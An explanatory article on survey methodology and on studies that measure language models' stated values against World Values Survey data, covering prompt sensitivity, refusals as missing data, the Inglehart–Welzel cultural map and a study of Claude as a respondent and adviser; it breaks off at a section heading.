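# Inferring a language model's values from surveys and conversations

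## What survey research needs before answers count as values

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It writes a reply one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a set of likely continuations. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

Some researchers give a language model a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and record the values it affirms when asked directly, called its *stated values*. Others read ordinary conversations and mark the values that appear in the model's replies, called its *expressed values*. Others describe concrete situations in which two values conflict and use the options the model picks to rank its values, called its *revealed priorities*. "Values" here means what a model affirms or shows in its output. None of these methods settles whether a model holds values as a person does.

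Each method uses text to infer something that isn't observed directly. Survey researchers have made this kind of inference about people for most of a century, and much of their literature is about how it goes wrong. For example, a questionnaire item (a single question or statement) might be "How important is it to you to respect authority?", with six possible answers from "not at all important" to "very important". Suppose 62% of respondents choose one of the top two answers. Before reporting that 62% of a country values respect for authority, a researcher needs to know who replied, how they came to their answers, and whether the answers reflect that value or something else.

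### Whom the answers describe

The *target population* is the group that the conclusion is about, such as all adults living in France. Researchers cannot reach all of them, so they start from a *sampling frame*, a list or procedure that gives access to most of them, such as a register of telephone numbers. They draw a sample from the frame, and the people in the sample who agree to answer are the *respondents*. People without a telephone never enter the frame, and some who pick up refuse to answer. If those who refuse think less of authority than the respondents do, the 62% is too high even though every respondent answered truthfully.

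Since the 1940s, survey researchers have gathered such problems into a framework called *total survey error*. The section *Total survey error* in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, describes this error as the sum of representation errors, which come from whom the researcher talks to, and measurement errors, which come from what the researcher learns in the conversation. Smith's *Total Survey Error* divides it much more finely, with separate entries for frame, selection, coverage and nonresponse and, for the conversation itself, wording, response scale, context and the interviewer.

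Collecting more answers does not alone fix these errors. Krosnick (1999), in the review *Survey Research*, notes that polls with unsystematic samples predicted that Dewey would win the 1948 American presidential election, which Truman won. He also reports that Visser and colleagues compared mail and telephone surveys that forecast statewide elections in Ohio over fifteen years. About 20% of people answered the mail surveys and about 60% answered the telephone surveys, yet the mail forecasts were off by 1.6% on average and the telephone forecasts by 5.2%. The people who answer need to resemble the population on the matter in question, and a large number of answers is weak evidence that they do.

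### How a person arrives at an answer

Measurement error can enter at any point between hearing a question and ticking a box. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides this process into four steps. The respondent first interprets the item. For example, "authority" might bring to mind the police, a parent, a priest or an employer. The respondent then retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and reports that judgment as one of the six available answers. While reporting, some people also edit their answer to agree with what they said earlier or to make a good impression.

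Most people recall only a sample of their beliefs about a topic, and the most accessible beliefs turn up too often. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that a stable attitude can therefore produce unstable answers. Earlier questions can also change how respondents interpret later ones. In one of their experiments, 12.5% of respondents favoured the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress, when asked after neutral questions. After a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured it, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. Support did not rise when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire (8.8%), and in a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was. Similarly, respondents are liable to read a question on authority as a question about the police if it follows ten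 questions about police violence.

Some respondents may have no opinion to report. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, examined an American election panel from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found only low correlations between people's answers from one round to the next. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on the issues and picked an answer almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Achen and other critics replied that people do hold stable attitudes, but vague questions make their answers unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the dispute as being about whether the instability comes from vague minds or vague questions.

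*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) argues that most people hold conflicting *considerations*, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue. When asked a question, a person averages over whichever considerations come to mind, and recently used ones come to mind more readily. The theory would explain why, when interviewers in 1980 asked the same Americans the same questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, against about 30% expected by chance. In a 1987 study, interviewers had some respondents think aloud about the key phrases of a question before answering it, and roughly 75% of them were at least somewhat conflicted. In May, one teacher in the study wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

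A simplified version of the theory shows roughly how much instability to expect. Suppose that a share *p* of a person's considerations favor respecting authority, and that the person draws one at random and answers accordingly. The chance of the same answer in two interviews is then *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.7 that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, even though nothing about the person has changed. If the person draws three considerations and goes with the majority, the chance rises to about 0.66.

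These accounts disagree about what a researcher gains by averaging many answers from one person. If Achen is right, the errors cancel and the true attitude remains. If Converse is right, averaging answers that reflect a non-attitude is like averaging coin tosses. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the average recovers the balance of the person's considerations, but only as that questionnaire brought them to mind. Earlier questions can shift that balance considerably. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. Part of the direct support for Zaller and Feldman's theory is a correlation of about .70 between people's answers and the thoughts they reported immediately afterwards. That correlation might also arise if people report thoughts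 that justify the answer they just gave, and Zaller and Feldman do not treat it as conclusive.

Answers also depend on how much effort the respondent makes. Krosnick calls it optimizing when a respondent works carefully through all four steps, weak *satisficing* when they go through the steps carelessly and settle for an acceptable answer, and strong satisficing when they skip retrieval and judgment altogether. Strong satisficers may agree with whatever the question asserts, take the midpoint of the scale, or choose at random. Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Researchers can look for signs of it in order effects. In the studies Krosnick reviews, these always favour options near the top when people choose from a written list of categories, and nearly always favour options near the end when an interviewer reads the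 list aloud.

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give the answer that looks good. In the standard example, more people say that they voted than actually did. Krosnick cautions against attributing the whole gap to people trying to look good. Part of it comes from faulty turnout figures and errors in checking the records, and Belli and colleagues reduced it significantly by warning respondents that they might misremember. Researchers can at least check answers about voting against records. No such records exist for attitudes like respect for authority, so the size of the distortion in those answers is unknown.

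### Reliability, validity and measurement invariance

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. Test theory writes an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus an error *E* that is unrelated to it. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*) = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

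Calling *T* the "true" score is misleading, because *T* is only the average score over endless repetitions and may reflect something other than the value the item is meant to measure. If one respondent always ticked the top box out of habit and another always ticked the middle one, the authority item would be perfectly reliable, but it would measure their ticking habits rather than their values.

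*Validity* is how well a measure captures the quality that the researcher claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) calls that quality a *construct* and defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Since nobody can inspect a construct directly, Cronbach and Meehl asked researchers to supply a theory around it. This theory, which they called a *nomological network*, is a set of laws that connect constructs with one another, and at least some of the laws must connect them with observable things. The researcher then tests predictions derived from the network. If the authority item measures what its name suggests, career soldiers should score higher than anarchists, and the scores should have little to do with unrelated traits such as reading speed.

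Ruling out rival interpretations of a test matters as much as confirming predictions. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aim, so it is fairly safe to reject the idea that the test measures academic ambition. Such evidence can only establish a degree of validity. For example, if a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then at least 16% (.40 squared) of the reliable variance in its scores is irrelevant to creativity.

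High agreement among a test's items does not establish validity and can even lower it. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of skill in interpreting data whose scores also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of the item's content. They also describe checking a test by giving it once with the instruction to tell the truth and once with the instruction to make a good impression on an employer. If such a temporary influence changes the scores greatly, they are a poor guide to how the person typically behaves.

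Comparisons between groups need a further condition, *measurement invariance*: equal scores must mean the same amount of the construct in every group or language. With *Y* for the answer, θ for the amount of the construct and *G* for the group, the condition is

P(*Y* | θ, *G*) = P(*Y* | θ)

Once a researcher knows how much a person values authority, knowing the person's country should not help predict their answer to a survey question about it. This condition fails if people in one country avoid the ends of any scale, or if the word for "authority" suggests lawful office in one language and brute power in another. National averages can then differ even when people in both countries value authority equally. High reliability within each country does not rule this out, because shifting everyone's answers by the same amount leaves them just as consistent.

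### What people do as separate evidence

Watching what people do seems like a way to avoid the many problems with survey answers. In 1934, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere published the best-known study of the gap between what people say and what they do. He had travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Of the 251 establishments they visited, only one refused them service. Six months later, he wrote to the hotels and restaurants to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

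The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. About half of the establishments never answered the letter, and the person who answered may not have been the clerk or waiter who served the couple. The letter was about an unnamed group, while the staff had met two particular guests who were well-mannered and accompanied by a white American. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, add that later readers have commonly misread the study as showing a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. An attitude in this sense is a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap was between the real attitude and what the questionnaire measured.

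Much of the gap in these studies comes from a mismatch between the question and the act. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe both attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. In the research they reviewed, strong relations appeared only where at least the target and the action corresponded closely. EBSCO's *Attitude-behavior consistency* gives the example that a person's attitude to attending religious services predicts attendance much better than their attitude to religion in general. By the same rule, the general item on respect for authority poorly predicts whether someone will obey one parking attendant on one afternoon, and a failure there would hardly count against the item. A tally of deferential acts across many settings would be a fairer test.

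Acts can also be misleading evidence of values. A hotel clerk may admit guests he dislikes to avoid a scene. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" serve as the standard for judging a test. He rates an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than the test was. An act is one more indicator of the construct, with its own errors. Acts are useful evidence because their errors differ from the errors in answers, so when the two agree, shared bias is a less likely explanation.

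### When the respondent is a language model

Suppose a researcher puts the authority item to a language model a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, and 620 replies fall in the top two answers. The result looks the same as the human survey's, but that survey questioned people with separate lives, so its 62% describes how a country divides. The model's replies all come from a single set of trained parameters. Their 62% describes the odds that the model will give one of those two answers to that exact wording. The researcher can even change the figure with a setting, usually called temperature, that controls how much chance goes into each reply. At a temperature of zero, nearly all the replies will be alike, which makes the result almost perfectly repeatable but no more valid.

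Asking a language model the same question a thousand times resembles asking one person who forgets the question each time. But a person has a biography and a mood whether or not an interviewer calls. A model has its parameters, and everything else that shapes its reply has to arrive as input: the question, the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and, in some products, stored notes about the user. Researchers who study people can at least try to treat context as a disturbance of something that was already there. A model never replies without some context, and even a bare questionnaire is a context that few users supply.

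A claim about a model's values therefore has to state which replies it covers. One workable definition of the population is *the model's replies over a stated distribution of prompts*. Call the distribution *D*, and let *s*(*r*) be the score that a reply *r* receives on the value in question. The target of the study is then

V(*D*) = the average of *s*(*r*), over prompts drawn from *D* and replies that the model gives to them.

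If a researcher draws *m* prompts from *D* and collects *k* replies to each, the sampling variance of the estimate is

*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

where *B* is the variance between prompts in their mean scores and *W* is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. Repeating the same prompts shrinks only the second term. Take invented figures for the six-point item, *B* = 1 and *W* = 0.25. A thousand replies to one prompt leave a standard error of about 1.0. Twenty replies to each of fifty prompts, again a thousand in all, bring it down to about 0.14. A researcher who repeated one prompt a thousand times and took the spread of those replies as the margin of error would report 0.016, which is correct for that prompt and far too small for the model. In practice *B* depends heavily on how much the replies vary with wording.

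Much of survey method applies to language models once *D* is fixed. The sampling frame is the collection of prompts the researcher can draw on, such as one company's conversation logs, and coverage error arises when that collection leaves out languages or uses that the claim includes. Refusals are a form of nonresponse. A forced-choice format, which allows only the listed options, reduces refusals, but Krosnick reports that people given such a list generally pick from it even when their best answer is not on it. Researchers also need to state the model's version, standing instructions and temperature, since changing any of them may change the replies. Two teams may well report different values for the same model, without either being wrong, because one drew its prompts from a questionnaire and the other from people seeking advice.

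The psychological explanations carry over to models less well than the statistics do. A model that favours the first option in a list produces the same pattern as a weak satisficer, but boredom is an unlikely cause, and remedies that work by raising motivation may do nothing. Shuffling the options helps whatever the cause. Social desirability is a harder problem because developers train chat models partly on people's judgments of which replies are better. That training may itself have produced a leaning towards answers people approve of, and there is no reason to expect that the model has a more candid answer to give. Promising it anonymity, as an interviewer might promise a person, probably does little. Researchers can still compare scores under different instructions, as Cronbach and Meehl describe, which at least shows how far the scores move when the model is instructed to make a good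 impression.

### Describing a model, comparing it with people, or using it in their place

A study's purpose determines how much of this it needs, and studies of models often mix several purposes. To *describe* a model, a researcher needs a defined *D*, enough prompts from it, and evidence that the scores correlate with the model's other behavior, but human data are optional.

To *compare* a model with human populations, the researcher needs all of that and measurement invariance between people and the model. Such a comparison might report that the model's answers are closer to Swedes' answers than to Egyptians'. The human reference is often the World Values Survey, a repeated cross-national survey of values. Even if its items worked equally well in every country, that would not show that they work the same way on a model. A model that mostly answers "important" because it leans towards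 agreeable options could score close to a country whose people do value authority.

Using a model as a *stand-in* for people is a different task. The researcher writes a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as, say, a sixty-year-old farmer in Poland, and hopes that many such replies will reproduce the results of a real survey. The replies must match those of real people of that description in their averages, their spread and the relations between items. Matching the averages is not enough, because a thousand identical replies could do that. The values the model affirms without a persona matter here only as a possible source of error.

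Evidence about how well a model imitates people is easy to confuse with evidence about its own values. A model that imitates a Polish farmer well has reproduced what such people say, as a competent novelist could, and this is no evidence about the values in its replies to everyone else. Firm and consistent stated values may make a model worse at imitating the farmer.

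## Placing models on the world map of cultural values

To compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries, many researchers use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which shows each country as a point. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built it from the World Values Survey and a similar European survey. The Institute for Futures Studies' page *World Values Survey* describes the horizontal axis as running from bare survival to quality of life, trust and self-realisation, the end that researchers call "self-expression". Countries where religion and respect for authority matter a great deal are low on the vertical axis, and more secular countries are high.

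Ten survey items determine a country's position on the map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, the country's priorities for the next ten years, and the qualities children should learn at home. Researchers average each country's answers to each item, put the items on a common scale and run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the items on which countries differ most. The top two sums become the axes and together account for more than 70% of the variation between countries. According to the World Values Survey, countries' positions relative to one another have been very stable since the early 1980s, though countries drift towards the upper right as they grow richer and better educated.

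The axes summarise how countries differ from each other. Signing petitions and accepting homosexuality move a country in the same direction on the map because countries high on one tend to be high on the other. A model's answers need not follow this pattern, and two models can be placed at the same point even if they gave quite different answers.

### From five GPT models to twelve models

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave the ten items to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries. All five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with an average position of (3.35, 0.50). The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, and many later studies cite it as evidence that language models lean Western. Tao and colleagues attributed the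 lean to the training text. They also suggested repeating the study with other developers' models and testing prompt wording more systematically.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, carried out such a repeat in the summer of 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They rebuilt the map from the 88 countries with complete data on all ten items, then wrote thirty versions of the standing instruction that precedes each question. Ten tell the model in a neutral tone that it is "an average human being", "a typical individual", "a world citizen" and so on. Ten use similar descriptions in a friendly tone, and ten are combative, demanding a frank and direct answer. In a separate run, they repeated one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, which are numbers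 that fix the chance element in a model's replies.

Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten landed in its self-expressive half. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 units from the earlier GPT average. This closeness is partly luck, because the models vary widely on the vertical axis, from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. The lean towards self-expression replicated well, but the more specific claim that models sit near Protestant Europe did not hold for every model.

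The training-text explanation also looks weaker, because three Qwen models all fell on the self-expressive side even though their Chinese developer trains heavily on Chinese text. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English. A later section covers how the survey language affects results.

### Noise compared with the differences between models

For each pair of a model and an item, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio from three standard deviations (SDs):

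NSR = (SD over seeds + SD over prompts) / SD between models

The last term is the spread of the models' average answers to the item. On the happiness item, where 1 means "very happy" and 4 means "not at all happy", GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.32 across seeds and 0.38 across prompts, and the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.59. The ratio is (0.32 + 0.38) / 0.59 = 1.19. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a single answer is larger than the typical difference between models, so one answer is little evidence of how GPT-4o differs from the rest.

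Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 pairs, and it exceeded 1 for 49 of them. The items on learning at home and respect for authority had the best median ratios, 0.00 and 0.42, and the item on abortion had the worst, 1.38. The table shows each model's average position under the neutral prompts and its ratios.

| Model | Horizontal | Vertical | Median NSR | Items with NSR above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
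| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
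| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Reliability alone is weak evidence of validity. Qwen2.5-3B passed the reliability check on every item, yet it sits so high on the vertical axis that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark it at the edge of their chart. They describe a low ratio only as a precondition for validity.

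Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. On average, both friendly and combative prompts moved the panel towards the self-expressive and secular corner, so a researcher who writes friendly prompts will tend to find that models look more Western.

### Problems with the ratio itself

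Adding the two standard deviations in the numerator overstates the noise. When two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation for GPT-4o on happiness is √(0.32² + 0.38²) = 0.50, and the ratio drops from 1.19 to 0.84. Nguyen and Ahmad say they chose the sum as a conservative upper bound. Adding the variances from their published figures instead leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs with a ratio above 1, so about a quarter of the failures result from adding the standard deviations.

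The ratio overcounts chance variation for the GPT models and undercounts it for Claude. The GPT models ran at their default temperature throughout, so their spread over prompts already includes some of the chance variation that the ratio adds again. Anthropic's programming interface (API) has no seed setting, and Nguyen and Ahmad recorded a spread over seeds of exactly zero for Claude on every item. That zero comes from the set-up and understates how much Claude's replies vary in ordinary use.

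The denominator is a bigger problem, because it makes a model's result depend on which other models are in the panel. Claude's answers on homosexuality, given on a ten-point scale, had a standard deviation of 1.23 across the thirty prompts, and 25 of the 29 other prompts produced a different answer from the reference prompt. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models' averages on that item had a standard deviation of 2.16. In a panel of more similar models, with a standard deviation of 1, the same answers would have a ratio of 1.23 and fail. Nguyen and Ahmad call the denominator the "cultural signal", but it measures differences between models. To test a claim that a model is closer to Denmark than to Poland, its variation across prompts should be compared with the spread between countries.

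The ratio also describes single answers, whereas each position on the map is an average over ten prompts. If the thirty prompts were drawn independently from a wider population, the standard error of GPT-4o's average happiness score would be 0.38/√30, or about 0.07, which is small beside 0.59. But they are not independent, because ten near-copies of a friendly instruction share any bias that friendliness introduces. The effective number of prompts may therefore be closer to three than to thirty. Generalizability coefficients, explained in a later section on validation, are better for judging such averages.

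All thirty prompts were persona prompts, which told the model to answer as a person. This was arguably necessary, since a question about pride in one's nationality makes no sense otherwise. But answers given under a persona are only indirect evidence of the model's own stated values. Some of the variation measured as noise may also be a correct response to differences in the prompts' meaning, since a "world citizen" might well be less proud of a nation than "an average person".

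Finally, the nine open-weight models are small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 42% failure rate for this panel may not hold for larger, newer models. A safer conclusion is that a published coordinate needs an error range that covers variation from wording as well as from repetition.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama3.1-8B refused the items on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts. AceGPT-7B, whose developers trained it further on Arabic text, refused the item on national pride every time. Neither model has a position on the map, because the calculation needs all ten answers. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded the refused items from their ratios. Entering a spread of zero for those items instead would have made a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

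Partial refusals still distort the remaining ratios. AceGPT-7B answered the item on God under only four of the thirty prompts. Those four answers happened to agree, so its spread across prompts counts as zero.

Refusals are unlikely to be random, since safety training makes models most reluctant to answer questions on contested topics, and several of those topics account for much of the separation between countries on the map. Filling in the missing answers doesn't solve this, because a model's position then depends partly on answers the researchers invented. When Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT-7B the midpoint for national pride, purely as an illustration, it landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern country nearby.

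Rewording a survey question can also make the answers noisier. In an earlier version of their study, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B. The new wording made the item the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. After they restored the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Option order, answer format and decoding

Prompt tone is one of many choices researchers make. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind studies of this kind, which they call stability, extrapolability and steerability. Stability means that a model's apparent culture stays the same when a question is presented differently but keeps its meaning. To test this, they gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions with data from fifteen countries. They listed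 the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the option's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so reversing a list could change a model's answers more than countries typically differ.

Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models show when they aren't asked directly about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the five models rated the results. The preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale, with the role in the prompt (hiring manager, applicant or career coach), and most of all when the models had to give reasons first. The size of that last effect is uncertain because the measure multiplies each condition's mean by its share of the answers before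 subtracting, so two conditions with equal means can appear to differ if their shares are unequal.

Results also depend on whether the scale has a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others, using choices between two options with no way to answer "equal". Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar comparisons of eleven countries. They found a ranking when it answered on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral option. The ranking may still reflect a real preference, since a model could have learned to give the neutral answer to any such question while still leaning one way when forced to choose. But it should be reported as a ranking under forced choice.

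Even with the question fixed, there are several ways to read off an answer. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three of them on 206 World Values Survey items:

- the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter,
- the probability that it assigns to the option's whole text,
- the option it picks in the text it actually writes, over ten samples.

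All three methods gave different answers when Shen and colleagues changed the prompt style, the order of the options or their labels. The second method was the most stable overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Stable answers aren't necessarily valid, so Shen and colleagues also had the models rate actions in everyday scenarios, such as whether to take in elderly parents or find them an assisted living facility. The survey answers correlated only weakly with these ratings. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test of behaviour, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios and the models only rated the actions.

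*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) adds two more choices: whether a model answers with a bare number or reasons step by step first, and whether its text comes from the usual random sampling or from *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next piece of text. Libovický asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 World Values Survey questions and measured how far their average answers were from national averages, using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

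When Mistral reasoned step by step and Libovický sampled its answers, it scored 0.022 against the American averages, which is about as close as one Western country is to another. With greedy decoding the score rose to 0.188, a much larger gap than the one between Germany and Iran.

Some of this gap comes from averaging itself. Suppose a country's average on an item is 0.5, and a model answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The average of many samples matches the country's exactly, while any single answer has a squared error of 0.25. Averaging moves a model towards the middle of the scale, where national averages already tend to be. Libovický recommends step-by-step answers and at least 100 samples, because they resemble ordinary use and give steadier estimates. That seems right for describing typical replies, but a closer match with national averages isn't in itself evidence that the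 method is more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning also didn't always bring models closer to those averages. EuroLLM's sampled answers moved further from the American averages, from 0.059 to 0.125.

### Matching averages without matching people

Averages also leave out how answers go together. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's *self-correlation distance* checks whether a model reproduces such links. For people, he correlates the answers to every pair of questions across respondents. For a model, he does the same across many sampled conversations, each of which contains the whole questionnaire. This gives two tables of correlations, *R*(human) and *R*(model), and the distance is the size of their difference:

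distance = ‖*R*(model) − *R*(human)‖

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so Libovický compares them with the distances between human populations, which range from 0.64 to 0.95. The models' distances are larger, from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral had the best match on averages (0.022), but its self-correlation distance was 1.62. Its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, as they would be if everyone in the country held a consistent ideology.

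This evidence matters more for using models as stand-ins for people than for describing a model. The format may also cause some of the rigidity. When a model's earlier answers are in the same conversation, it can stay consistent with them, and that alone would strengthen the correlations. People also see their earlier answers, but it is unknown whether the effect is equally strong for them.

### Asking a model to answer for a country

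Khan and colleagues use "steerability" for the assumption that a prompt can make a model answer like people of a particular culture. They asked models to answer for each of fifteen countries and compared the results with the human data. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries' answers were from one another. A second prompt, which software had optimised using half of the questions and their human answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94, so by this measure another country's answers were still, on average, a better guide than the model's.

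However, the comparison puts models at a disadvantage, because national data combine many people's answers and fall at moderate values, while a model's answer at temperature zero is a single point on the scale. One Nigerian's answers would also differ somewhat from the Nigerian average. The ratios are strong evidence against replacing a national sample with one reply, but weaker evidence that models know nothing about national differences.

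Other results suggest that models have learned something about how values differ between countries. Tao and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71–81% of countries. Shen and colleagues also found an improvement for nearly all their models, though it was often small in the text the models wrote. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries bunched together near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. A country prompt can therefore move a model's answers in the right direction while still leaving the countries much closer together than they are in people's answers.

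The remaining assumption that Khan and colleagues test, extrapolability, is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions of national culture from an older survey framework by Geert Hofstede, then regrouped them using every smaller subset of those dimensions. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping hardly better than chance, both in the human data and in the models' simulated answers. This weakens any study that finds a model "Scandinavian" on gender roles and assumes the same about religion or the economy.

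### Claude as a survey respondent and as an adviser

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey items on which countries differ strongly. The constitution is a written set of principles that Anthropic uses in training Claude. Pourdavood presented each item both as the original survey question and as a request for advice, since most people who bring values to a chat assistant want help with a problem. For the item on homosexuality, the request came from a father who wrote that his son had just come out as gay and that the family disagreed about how to respond.

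Claude's direct answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked fourteenth at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. Pourdavood describes these positions as beyond all human populations.

An answer outside the range of national averages can still be one that real people give. On homosexuality, Claude answered 10, "always justifiable", while the highest national average was 9.02, which is possible only if some people also answered 10. Any individual who picks the end of a scale will usually fall outside the range of national averages, and Pourdavood acknowledges that such ceiling effects may make Claude's answers look more extreme than they are. Claude was unusual in how consistently it chose end points,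 including the most tolerant answer on all eight items about unwelcome neighbours.

Claude also answered consistently, giving the same answer in all five runs at temperature 1.0 on 40 of the 47 items. But all five runs used the same wording, so the zero-width error ranges for those items reflect only random variation between replies, not the effect of changing the wording. In Nguyen and Ahmad's figures, the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to the same question about homosexuality under most of the alternative prompts. The two studies used different model versions and instructions, so wording may not explain the whole contrast.

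Pourdavood varied one part of the set-up, the standard instruction telling Claude that it was completing a survey and should select the option that best represented its view. Without any instruction, refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4% of replies, and Claude refused 22 items every time. Among the 33 items that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, the answers correlated at 0.98. Pourdavood concludes that the instruction gives Claude permission to state positions it already has. The high correlation supports this only for those 33 items. The refused items have no answers without the instruction to compare against. They include questions about religious belief, where the instruction may have created an answer that Claude would not otherwise give.

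Another instance of Claude read each reply to the requests for advice and placed it on the survey's scale. A human coder who checked 40 replies agreed closely with these placements. In about 61% of replies, Claude set out several views and leaned towards one; in 30% it gave a clear recommendation, and in only 3.5% it deferred to the user's own culture or values.

Pourdavood then added "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries to each request. In three quarters of the comparisons with national data, the coded position did not change. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's average 60% of the time. This test differs from Khan and colleagues' steering. A user in Egypt who asks about a gay son hasn't asked Claude to answer as an Egyptian would, and Claude could give the same advice in every country and still be able to describe Egyptian opinion accurately.

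Pourdavood suggests that the constitution pushes Claude's values beyond those of the societies its authors came from. His replication with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced nearly the same profile (a correlation of 0.96), but both models come from the same developer and had similar training, so the agreement can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text or human feedback. The two formats are also hard to compare at the extremes, since the coding model never scored advice above 9 on a ten-point scale, while the direct answers often reached 10. Because Pourdavood doesn't report item-by-item agreement between the direct answers and the advice, his study doesn't establish how well Claude's answer to a survey question predicts the advice it gives the father.

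## A values questionnaire against replies to everyday questions

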